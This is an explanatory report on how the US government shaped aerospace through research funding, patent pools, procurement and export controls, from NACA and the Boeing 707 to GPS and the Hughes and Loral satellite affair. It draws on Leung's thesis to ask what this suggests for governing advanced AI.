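# How the United States shaped aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and what that suggests about who will govern advanced AI

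## What makes a technology strategic, and how can a government steer it?

For much of the twentieth century the United States led the world in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers). All three brought wealth to private companies and affected national security. The federal government, firms and scientists argued for decades over who should pay for the work, who could publish it and who could sell it abroad. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises the same questions. The main comparative study of the older cases is Leung's (2019) Oxford doctoral thesis in international relations, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* Leung argued that the politics of these older technologies can be used to make predictions about AI. That argument depends on the technologies really being of one kind.

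### General-purpose and strategic technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1992 working paper. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) defines it as a technology that people use widely, that engineers can keep improving, and that makes further inventions possible in the fields that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example, and it also shows how long the benefits can take. Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) dates Edison's first commercially successful power system to 1878 but finds that electrifying factories had no measurable effect on productivity until well into the twentieth century. Ruttan attributes close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s to the electric utilities. A private investor who paid for the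 early work would have waited decades for a return, and most of the gains would have gone to other people.

Leung defines a narrower category, the strategic general-purpose technology, as one that could deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security. States, firms and researchers therefore all take a central political interest in it. Such a technology has three properties.

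The first is economic value, which Leung says the developers must be able to capture themselves. She adds this condition to exclude things like transport infrastructure, which raises national income in the long run but gives a private builder little reason to build it.

A technology has the second property, security relevance, if it has military value or carries security risks. It has military value if it gives an armed force a new capability or strengthens an old one. Leung divides security risks into malicious use, accidents, and "structural" risks, which are unintended harms that build up because competitors have strong reasons to press ahead and little reason to coordinate.

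The last property is generality, which keeps researchers involved long after the first products reach the market, because new uses require new research. Generality also tends to make a technology dual-use, which usually means that it serves both commerce and defence. Optical fibre, for example, carries internet traffic and improves missile guidance. The term also has a broader sense, common in biology, of a technology that can do both good and harm, whoever holds it.

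Profit attracts firms, security attracts the state, and open-ended research attracts scientists. Any technology that meets the definition is therefore likely to have all three actors wanting a say.

### Seven candidates, three cases

Leung rated seven technologies on the three properties.

| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | General purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate |
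| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low |

She chose the three technologies that scored highest overall. She also wanted technologies that had developed all the way from basic research to a mature industry, in a country that was a leading technological power at the time, which led her to the United States.

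Some of these one-word ratings are easy to dispute, and the low mark for microprocessors on security is the hardest to accept. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats integrated circuits, which include microprocessors, as strategic from 1980 onwards, partly because only a few plants can make the chips used in military aircraft, radar and electronic-warfare systems. Military interest began even earlier. According to Ruttan, the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories by 1953, and defence buyers took almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960. Those figures predate the microprocessor, so they do not refute Leung's rating by themselves. But Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds since 2022, which makes a "low" rating hard to defend now.

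The mark also affects the choice of cases. If "high" is worth three points, "moderate" two and "low" one, biotechnology and cryptography score nine, aerospace eight, and microprocessors and nuclear technology seven each. If microprocessors were rated "high" on security, they would overtake aerospace. Leung would then have had to consider an industry whose commercial customers soon outgrew its military ones, a history unlike that of rockets and fighter aircraft and arguably closer to that of AI. The National Science Board includes semiconductors among its historical examples of general-purpose technologies and names none of Leung's three, though cryptography could fall under "digital technology".

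Nuclear technology is a harder call. Ruttan counts nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies that American defence spending did much to create, alongside aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. His own history of it rather supports Leung, however. The electric utilities assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water", and by the end of the 1970s concerns over safety, health and the environment had stopped the industry's expansion. A technology whose main civilian product is electricity, which coal and gas also supply, has not shown much generality. (Ruttan's list needs some caution in any case: a *Review article* on his book in the *Economics of Peace and Security Journal* judged the underlying research too casual for its conclusions.)

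Cryptography's "high" rating for economic value fits poorly with Leung's own condition that developers capture the gains. Encryption makes online banking and shopping possible, but the banks and shops collect most of the money, and many of the best ciphers are free for anyone to use. The case for biotechnology is stronger. Ding and Dafoe cite an empirical test which found that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, behaves as a general-purpose technology.

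### Strategic to whom?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who worked at the same Oxford research centre as Leung, ask which technologies *should* have the attention of a country's leaders, whereas Leung asks which ones will draw in powerful actors. They answer that leaders should attend to assets with important "rivalrous externalities". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people making the decision. It is rivalrous when it makes a country gain or lose relative to its rivals.

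Their example of nitrates, a raw material for explosives, shows how the parts fit together. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply. This made business sense for each German buyer. The danger was a naval blockade, which would harm the whole army but barely affect the buyer's accounts, so no firm had a good reason to pay for a second source in advance. The British blockade then cut off the imports, which hurt Germany and gave Britain an advantage. Only the German state was in a position to weigh that risk beforehand.

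Ding and Dafoe express the idea as a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

"Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. Because the terms are multiplied, a value near zero for any of them makes the product small. Machine guns are essential to an infantry platoon, but nearly every country can make or buy them, so they score close to zero on externality. Basic science publications greatly benefit outsiders, but rival nations can read them too, so they score low on nationalization.

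The nitrate case is one of dependency, where a rival or an accident could cut off supply. Ding and Dafoe describe two further situations. In one, early leaders gain an advantage that newcomers can hardly overcome. In aircraft engines, for example, Chinese defence firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support. In the other, a technology improves so many activities that nobody who pays for it sees the full return. Military services can neglect these wider benefits as easily as companies do. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them.

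On this view officials can be wrong about what is strategic, and Ding and Dafoe find that American officials often were during the 1980s rivalry with Japan. In 1986 the US government classed the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although many machine tools were standard products that several countries made. It overlooked a kind of rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets until the only producer announced in 1988 that it was closing. Leung's definition tracks political attention, which is therefore an uncertain sign that a technology warrants it. The two approaches are best used together, Leung's to explain why a government steps in and Ding and Dafoe's to judge whether it had good reason to.

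### Six tools

A government that wants to steer a technology has roughly six ways to do so.

Research grants pay scientists to work on subjects the government cares about, usually with conditions attached. These conditions can constrain scientists who accept the money much as a law would, but they don't affect those who rely on private funding.

A government can use procurement to decide what an industry learns to build, if it is a big enough customer. Military buyers of early semiconductors followed a policy of "second sourcing", which required a second supplier for the same part, and Ruttan credits this policy with spreading knowledge and bringing new firms into the business. The government loses influence when other customers become more important. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon's weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, and it tried to impose a single one, Ada.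 Commercial software was advancing much faster by then, and according to Ding and Dafoe, the Ada programme kept military software more separate from it.

Patents and antitrust law shape the structure of an industry. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for a limited term. Antitrust law lets the government restrain or break up a firm that abuses a dominant position. Antitrust enforcement can also limit a patent holder's control over its inventions. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T, the parent of Bell Laboratories, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly free of charge.

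Safety regulation requires a company to show that its product meets a standard, often before it goes on sale, as with airliners and new medicines.

Secrecy rules limit knowledge to people with security clearance and make it a crime to share it with anyone else. They can also apply to private inventors, since a 1951 law lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention.

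Export control, finally, requires a seller to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

Grants and procurement give a government less influence over a field when its share of the money in that field shrinks. Ruttan notes that by the turn of the century defence procurement had fallen to less than half of its 1985 peak. Legal tools do not weaken in the same way because, as Leung observes, only the state has the authority to make or change national law. It can still refuse a licence, for example, when it is no longer the main customer.

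The tools are spread over many agencies. These are the ones that matter most here.

| Agency | What it does |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Runs the armed forces and buys their equipment; since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War |
| DARPA (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) | Funds risky, long-range research for the Defense Department, mostly in outside laboratories |
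| NASA (National Aeronautics and Space Administration) | Runs the civilian space programme and aeronautics research |
| NIH (National Institutes of Health) | Funds most federal biomedical research and sets conditions on its grants |
| NSA (National Security Agency) | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own; part of the Defense Department |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Sets technical standards, including those for encryption in civilian federal agencies; part of the Commerce Department |
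| Commerce Department | Promotes American business and also licenses exports of dual-use goods |

### How export control works

Most US export controls are based on two lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons, other items it treats as arms, and the technical data needed to make them. Nearly every export of a listed item needs a licence, even to a friendly country, and manufacturers must register with the department even if they never sell abroad. The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. Whether these need a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a machine that can be exported to Germany without a licence may need one for China. Most ordinary goods are on neither list and need no licence unless the destination or the buyer is under restriction.

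The lists also differ in how they treat American parts in foreign products. A foreign manufacturer can usually build a modest proportion of Commerce-controlled parts into its goods and sell them without asking Washington. The Munitions List has no such allowance, so one small component can bring the whole product under the State Department's control, and some foreign customers avoid American parts because of this. Just moving a technology from one list to the other can therefore greatly change its market, which is why American companies fought over the listing of satellites and encryption software.

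Export controls can also defeat their own purpose. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking machines, a market in which American firms held about half the sales. Refusing to sell the machines to China exploits its dependence, but the lost sales may go to European and Japanese competitors, who can spend the revenue on catching up.

US export law also covers knowledge shared inside the country, under a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats it as an export to the colleague's home country, and the employer may need a licence first. A conversation or a look at a drawing can also count as an export. The rule does not apply to sharing with citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee status. It most affects laboratories and technology companies, because they hire from all over the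 world. Universities have one large exemption, for published information and for basic research whose results they intend to publish. Research loses this exemption if the researchers agree that a sponsor may withhold the results.

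## How did military demand build the American aerospace industry?

Procurement did more than any other government tool to build American aerospace, but the first federal step was to pay for research. In March 1915 Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) through a rider to the Navy's funding bill. NASA's *110 Years Ago* explains that the United States had fallen behind other powers in aviation only eleven years after the Wright brothers' first flight. NACA began with twelve volunteers and a budget of $5,000, and at first it mostly coordinated work others were already doing.

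### Research, patents and airmail

NACA became much more useful once it had laboratories. The first opened at Langley Field, Virginia, in 1920, and in 1927 NACA completed a wind tunnel big enough for a full-size airframe. Both civilian and military designers could use the results. One result was an engine cover, the "NACA cowl", which greatly reduced the drag of air-cooled engines. NACA did not patent it, and Douglas built it into the DC-3, the most successful airliner of the 1930s. The research cost little. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) puts NACA's total funding from 1915 to 1940 at $81 million in 1972 prices. NASA, which later took over NACA's work, spent more than three times as much on aeronautics in a single year of the late 1970s.

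By 1917 a patent dispute was a more urgent worry for the army and navy. The Wrights had patented a way of keeping an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and they claimed that the patent also covered the hinged flaps that a rival, Glenn Curtiss, used for the same purpose. They sued Curtiss in 1909, and he lost the case in 1914. He then made a small change to his controls, so the Wright company had to sue again. Its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each aeroplane and threatened to sue practically every manufacturer, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988). Some firms hesitated to accept military contracts for fear of being sued.

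NACA proposed that the manufacturers pool their patents. Wright-Martin wanted a royalty of 5 percent, and NACA offered 1.25 percent. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, NACA could promise large orders to firms that agreed and threaten "condemnation", the compulsory taking of the patents. Congress passed legislation that would have allowed this, and the firms gave in. In July 1917 they formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts how critics soon attacked it as an "air trust".

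Under the agreement, each member could use every other member's airframe patents. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each collect no more than $2 million. Later patents earned a royalty only if arbitrators judged them a real advance. The arbitrators refused 87 of the 159 claims they considered between 1929 and 1935.

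Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the usual account, in which the government broke a deadlock that private firms could not. They argue that manufacturers faced no real patent barrier, because the government dominated the market. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2014), they point out that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court, and that he went on to build the leading American aircraft business. They suspect that the government abused its power as the dominant buyer to get the patents cheaply. Wright-Martin's demands for money suggest that the legal threat was real, though they don't show that it halted production. Both accounts agree that royalties were low because the government wanted them low and firms with few civilian customers could hardly refuse. The pool lasted until 1975,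 when the Justice Department had it dissolved, arguing that it weakened competition in innovation.

Most military orders ended after the First World War, and airlines could not yet support themselves by carrying passengers. Airmail gave them a steadier income. The Kelly Air Mail Act of 1925 let private contractors carry domestic mail on generous terms, and many of these contractors were subsidiaries of aircraft manufacturers. A second law, in 1930, was explicitly meant to improve the aircraft. It paid carriers for space instead of weight, so they earned the full fee even when a mail plane flew half empty, and it paid extra for multiple engines, radio and navigation equipment. This gave airlines a reason to buy better aircraft, and manufacturers supplied them with the Boeing 247 and the DC-3. But the award of the contracts caused a scandal, and in 1934 Congress required that contracts go to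 the lowest bidder and that manufacturers give up their airlines.

Federal rules continued to shape civilian demand for decades. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled interstate fares and routes. Because airlines could not undercut each other, they competed by flying newer aircraft, and often paid part of the price in advance to get them sooner. Mowery cites a study of more than 40 aircraft types in service between 1946 and 1965, in which the big interstate airlines were first to introduce all but two. Airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, competed on price and modernised more slowly. Interstate passengers paid for the newer aircraft through higher fares. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that deregulation would save passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

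### From bombers to airliners

The Second World War changed the scale of the industry. Manufacturers came out of it with large research departments, and the armed forces replaced NACA as the main public source of research money. Between 1945 and 1982, the American aircraft industry spent about $104 billion on research and development, in 1972 prices. The Defense Department provided $77 billion of this and the companies $17.4 billion. The companies paid for a much larger share of non-military research, almost 64 percent by 1969.

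The Pentagon's orders helped the airlines, though that was not their purpose. Bomber contracts paid engineers to solve problems of wing and engine design, and they could reuse the solutions. The government also owned much of the factory space. Fortune's *The selling of the 707* (1957) reported that Boeing owned only 30 percent of its floor space and leased much of the rest from the government. Long production runs also made the workforce more efficient. By most estimates, each doubling of the number of airframes built cuts the cost per airframe by as much as 20 percent. A company with this experience could attempt an airliner that it could not have afforded to develop from scratch.

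Engines benefited most from military support. The military paid for all the development of the first American jet engine, which used British technology. In the 1960s, military research for the C-5A transport led to the high-bypass engine, which pushes much of its air around the hot core to burn less fuel. Commercial versions later powered the Boeing 747 and several Airbus models.

### One prototype, two markets

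Boeing's first jet transport shows each step. In 1952 the company had plenty of military work but a poor record with airlines. It had sold only 56 of its latest airliner, the Stratocruiser, and lost more than $13 million on them. Sales of a military version, the KC-97 tanker, more than covered the loss, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dash 80*. America's nuclear bombers could not reach all their Soviet targets without tankers to refuel them in flight.

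The KC-97 had propellers, however, and could not keep up with jets. A bomber had to descend to meet it, and then both aircraft went into a shallow dive so the tanker could gain speed. The bomber burned some of its new fuel climbing back up. Even so, the Air Force at first declined to help pay for a jet tanker. In May 1952 Boeing's president, William Allen, persuaded his board to build a jet prototype that could win over both airlines and generals. The board approved $15 million, and the prototype ultimately cost $16 million.

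The prototype was the Model 367-80, or "Dash 80". Its wings were swept back 35 degrees, like those of Boeing's B-47 and B-52 bombers, and its engines hung below the wings in pods, an arrangement that began with the B-47. It first flew on 15 July 1954, during an Air Force competition for a jet tanker. According to Marcell's Air Force history, *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*, the Air Force judged Lockheed's design the best, but it existed only on paper. Boeing's prototype was already flying, and the Air Force had ordered 29 Boeing tankers as a stopgap. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, did not want to maintain two tanker fleets. Boeing got the contract and eventually built 732 of the tankers, now called the KC-135.

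Airlines began ordering Boeing's 707 only late in 1955, more than a year after the Air Force first ordered the KC-135 tanker. The Air Force had agreed to let Boeing build commercial jets too, and a photograph in Boeing's archives shows one production line making wings for both planes. By the end of 1959 Boeing had built 100 of the airliners.

It's an exaggeration to say, as people often do, that Allen bet the company on the prototype. Boeing had sales of $739 million and a profit of $14 million in 1952, according to its annual report, as quoted by the trade site AirlineRatings. The prototype cost more than a year's profit but only about 2 percent of a year's sales, and Boeing had $1.6 billion of orders in hand. Boeing took the larger risk later. By 1957 it was investing some $185 million in the 707, more than its net worth the year before.

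It is harder to say how much of this the taxpayer covered. Boeing paid for the prototype with its own money, most of which it had earned on military contracts. It later tried to count the cost of a prototype built without a government contract, presumably this one, against its military business for 1952. That would have reduced the profits the government could reclaim as excessive, but the United States Tax Court refused in *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board* (1962). Mowery argues that the tanker programme bore a major share of the 707's development costs. As evidence, he compares the 707 with the Douglas DC-8, a similar jet with no military counterpart. By the end of 1960, Douglas had written off $298 million on the DC-8 and Boeing $165 million on the 707. The gap is suggestive, but both figures may reflect production troubles as well as development, and the older study from which Mowery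 takes them says only that the tanker programme "may" have carried some of the cost.

Military work became less useful to airliner design after the late 1960s, as military aircraft and airliners diverged. Sometimes the military adapted civilian designs, as with the KC-10 tanker of the 1980s, which was a version of the DC-10 airliner.

### Sputnik and the two space programmes

The space industry grew out of the aircraft industry. Sixteen companies dominated American missile-making in 1959, and Leung notes that eight of them, including the six largest, were established aircraft firms. Satellite research was well under way before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had predicted in 1946 that satellites would have great military value. In March 1955 the Air Force set out its requirements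 for a strategic satellite.

Sputnik made the matter urgent, partly because the Soviets launched it on the same model of rocket they had used six weeks earlier for the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile. Opinion polls in Western Europe after the launch found that large majorities thought the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in science and military power.

In response, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, and Congress created NASA the same year. NACA had wanted to lead the civilian space effort itself, and in a sense it did, because NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with NACA's laboratories, its 8,000 employees and its annual budget of $100 million.

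The most valuable early satellites were secret, and most of the American public saw only the civilian part of the space effort. In August 1960 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recovered film that a satellite had taken over the Soviet Union, on a flight that was officially a civilian mission called Discoverer 14. The government then created the National Reconnaissance Office to manage spy satellites, and did not admit that the office existed until 1992. Leung estimates that about 70 percent of the satellites launched during the Space Race, including Soviet ones, were military.

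The division let NASA publish its results and work with foreign scientists while the intelligence agencies kept theirs secret. But military activity still affected everyone else in orbit. In 1962 an American nuclear test in space, Starfish Prime, destroyed by some estimates as many as a third of the satellites then flying. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited such tests the following year.

Aerospace scientists had less independence than the importance of their work might suggest. Universities such as the California Institute of Technology did much of the early rocket research with military money. Leung finds that researchers in the field mostly identified with the agency or company that employed them, rather than with a scientific community of their own. RAND's analysts influenced space policy, but as advisers to the Air Force. The important bargains were therefore between the government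 and firms.

### Apollo

The largest of these bargains followed President Kennedy's promise, in May 1961, to land a man on the moon before the end of the decade. His defence secretary and the head of NASA had jointly advised him that civilian projects of this kind were part of the Cold War contest, even if they had no direct military, commercial or scientific purpose.

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion. The agency's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966, and it spent 80 to 90 percent of its money through contracts. By the mid-1960s, roughly ten contractor employees worked on NASA projects for every NASA employee. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, and Grumman, a maker of naval fighters, built the lunar lander. Although Apollo was a civilian programme, it bought most of its hardware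 from military suppliers. It also left them dependent on continued political support, and NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first landing.

### Comsat and the private satellite

By contrast, companies paid for much of the early research on communications satellites. Leung reports that the necessary technologies all existed by the time Sputnik flew. AT&T invested heavily, as did Hughes Aircraft, which spent its own money from 1959 to 1961 on a satellite that would circle the earth once a day, matching its rotation. Hughes then persuaded NASA and the Defense Department to fund the rest of the work, and the resulting satellite, Syncom 2, went into orbit in July 1963.

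Private firms could build satellites, but they still needed government rockets to launch them and had no authority to negotiate a worldwide network with foreign states. The government also worried that AT&T would extend its dominance of the telephone business into space. In 1962, Congress considered three bills. Senator Robert Kerr's would have given the system to a group of existing telecommunications companies, while Senator Estes Kefauver's would have made it entirely publicly owned. The Kennedy administration proposed a private company, with the government responsible for regulation, research, launches and dealings with foreign countries.

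The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 largely followed the administration's plan. It created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a for-profit company that sold shares to telecommunications companies and the public. The president supervised Comsat, and the State Department guided its foreign negotiations. In return, Comsat had an effective monopoly, and NASA launched the company's satellites at cost. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 that more than 60 countries had joined by 1970.

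Kennedy wanted a global satellite communications system with American technology at its centre, partly to draw non-aligned countries closer to the United States. The government achieved this without paying for the whole system or becoming its main customer. Its control over launches, foreign policy and the terms of Comsat's charter was enough, even though firms had done much of the inventing.

### A military signal for everyone

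The government paid for and owned the entire Global Positioning System (GPS). The Defense Department began it in 1973 to guide forces and weapons, and launched the first satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, and needs four satellites to find its position and correct its own clock.

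GPS satellites sent an encrypted signal for military users and a simpler one that anybody could receive. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. But from 1990 the Air Force made the open signal less accurate to deny enemies its full benefit.

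Within months American troops needed that signal themselves. The military had too few receivers of its own for the Gulf War of 1991, so the army bought thousands of commercial ones, and the Air Force temporarily stopped degrading the signal so that these receivers would work properly. President Clinton ended the practice permanently in 2000. By then surveyors, shipping companies and farmers relied on GPS, and the government had to consider a large group of civilian users whenever it thought about restricting the system.

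### Could the money have earned more elsewhere?

GPS is one of the economist Mariana Mazzucato's favourite examples. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments often take the greatest early risks in new technology, while private firms arrive later and collect the rewards. Her best-known case is the smartphone, which depends on GPS and the internet. Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that a useful by-product of a military programme is not evidence that officials foresaw it, and that a list of successes leaves out what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money.

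Aviation's civilian gains were large. In 1972 prices, the fleet that carried domestic passengers in 1983 cost $5.8 billion to run, and Mowery estimated that carrying the same passengers in DC-3s would have cost almost $18 billion more. That one-year saving equals about a sixth of everything the aircraft industry spent on research from 1945 to 1982. Mowery calls the calculation illustrative, since higher fares would have kept many of those passengers at home. The military was also not responsible for all of the saving. Much of it came from gradual changes to aircraft already in service, such as lengthening the DC-8, which raised its capacity from 123 passengers to 251.

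McCloskey and Mingardi make the stronger case about intentions. The Air Force bought tankers to refuel bombers, and nobody justified the B-47 on the grounds that it might lead to better airliners. A government that wanted better airliners could have paid for them directly, and NACA's early record suggests that this might have been cheap. Apollo even took resources away from such work, and a 1966 report prepared for the Senate concluded that the space budget had probably held back NASA's aircraft research.

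Their point about the lost alternatives is harder to test. It assumes the money would have been available for something more productive, but Congress approved most of it out of fear of the Soviet Union. Without that fear, some of it might have gone to civilian research, but much might have gone to lower taxes or other programmes, and nobody has measured the growth those would have produced. Direct funding of civilian aircraft could also fail. The government supported a supersonic airliner for years, but Congress cancelled it in 1971 before any prototype had flown.

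Mazzucato's case is therefore strongest as history. Public money paid for risky work on jet engines and satellite navigation that later proved valuable to civilians. This does not show that military spending is a good way to produce economic growth, because most of the $77 billion went into research on military aircraft, and the civilian benefits depended on how closely military needs happened to match commercial ones. They matched closely for a jet tanker in 1954, but much less so for the military aircraft of the 1970s.

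## What happened when satellites and rockets became commercial goods?

In the 1970s, a company that wanted to put a satellite into orbit had to buy the launch from NASA. American manufacturers built large rockets only for NASA and the Defense Department, so the government was practically the only launch provider in the Western world, according to *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now licenses private launches. Europe broke this monopoly with its Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

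In the late 1970s, the US government decided to replace almost all of its rockets with the reusable Space Shuttle, and in 1983 it stopped paying to produce them. The Shuttle could not fly often enough to carry every American satellite, so some rocket manufacturers offered to sell launches themselves. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, said that a company trying to sell launches might have to go through as many as 17 agencies.

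The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for launch licensing. It also set insurance rules and gave private companies access to government launch sites. Few companies took up the offer, because they could not compete with the subsidised Shuttle.

Then, on 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart after take-off, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the rest of the fleet. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission* reported that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites. President Reagan allowed a few exceptions, mainly for satellites that only the shuttle could carry. From 1988 federal agencies had to buy launches from private companies, and in August 1989 McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed commercial flight to orbit. The 1984 Act had allowed companies to compete, but they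 had little business until the government stopped selling cheap commercial launches and became their customer.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The shortage of launches after Challenger also sent American companies abroad. *Private Launchers Can Ease America's Space Vehicle Crisis* (Copulos, 1986) noted with some alarm that by June 1986 some were turning even to China. Reagan agreed in 1988 to let China launch American-made satellites. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress required a presidential waiver for each project, but waivers were not hard to get. *China* (Kan, 2003), a history written for Congress, counts 13 waivers under the first President Bush and President Clinton, covering 20 satellite projects.

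China's Long March rockets were closely related to its long-range missiles, and several models used the same booster as the CSS-4 intercontinental missile. Long March launches failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, each time destroying an American-built satellite. Insurers wanted outside engineers to confirm the cause before they would cover another flight. But explaining why a rocket failed also helps to fix it, and the same fix might work in a missile.

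Hughes had built the satellites lost in 1992 and 1995. The U.S. House of Representatives later found that, after the first failure, Hughes passed on technical information without the proper licence, though a government official seems to have approved it. After the second, a single licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments. Defense officials concluded in 1998 that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to correct serious errors in calculating the forces on a rocket and its nose cone. China disputed this, saying in a reply available from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) that it already had long experience with nose cones and had not reinforced the design afterwards.

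The 1996 failure destroyed a satellite built by Loral, another American company. Wah Lim, a Loral executive, chaired a review committee of engineers from several companies. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing without US government monitors. Loral maintained that the committee had only agreed with China's own diagnosis of a bad solder joint in the guidance system. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the reviewers disputed the Chinese findings, which is closer to giving advice. The committee's secretary faxed its report to China before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral says it notified the government as soon as its executives found out.

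American agencies disagreed about the damage. A Defense Department office concluded in 1997 that the two companies had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles, while the CIA saw no proliferation concern. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 1999 that no American technology was in the missiles China had already deployed, and that help from other countries had probably mattered more. The committee still thought the information could improve future missiles. The most likely harm, and the main concern of a 1998 government review, was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies trace a fault, a skill that would make any rocket more reliable.

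### Congress takes over the list

The affair became public in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and Clinton had just granted a waiver for another Loral satellite. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the donations had bought the decision, but by then the matter had become political. The House voted 364 to 54 in May to ban satellite exports to China, and 409 to 10 in June to set up an investigating committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

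Congress moved all commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999, but did not ban the exports. Clinton signed the law in October 1998, two months before the Cox committee approved its report and seven months before the public could read it. The committee concluded that both companies had broken export law and helped China's missile programme, but both denied it.

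The new law fitted the Hughes case better than the Loral case. In 1995 the Commerce Department had licensed the Hughes satellite and mishandled the report. But Clinton's transfer of the remaining commercial satellites to Commerce took effect only in November 1996, about six months after Loral's engineers had met the Chinese. Discussing the rocket also required the State Department's permission, regardless of which list the satellite was on.

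The law was also unusually rigid. Satellites were the only dual-use items whose controls the president could not ease once they became widely available, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). The controls also covered any part modified for use in a satellite, and Leung reports that even shipments of screws ran late. Manufacturers had to pay for government monitoring of many foreign launches, but the monitoring did not always match the risks. In Russia, a manufacturer had to provide security for an empty table that had held a satellite, while the law required no monitoring of American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

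Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002 for $20 million, of which it would spend $6 million on its own compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed early in 2003 to pay $32 million. By then the Justice Department had dropped its criminal investigations. Leung argues that the companies paid anyway to protect their chances of getting future licences. The State Department could thus put pressure on them without proving its case in court.

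### How much business did the controls cost?

American manufacturers lost a large share of the satellite market around the time the law changed. The best-known estimate of the loss comes from a 2007 study by the Commerce Department's export-control office and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeated the estimate, which appears below with two others.

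| What the estimate measures | US share before | US share after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Orders for large commercial satellites, compared with Europe's | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) | Kan, from industry figures |
| Worldwide market for satellite components | 90% (1995) | 56% (1999) | Leung |

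The last two rows are weak evidence. Orders fell from 19 satellites to 13, and the industry association that published the figures chose to start from a peak year. The component figures end in 1999, when the new rules had been in force for less than ten months, so much of that decline probably had other causes.

The 2007 study also estimated, from 202 company replies, that lost foreign sales averaged $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. That figure could be too high, because companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the rules for lost sales, or too low, because companies could not count customers who had never asked them for a price.

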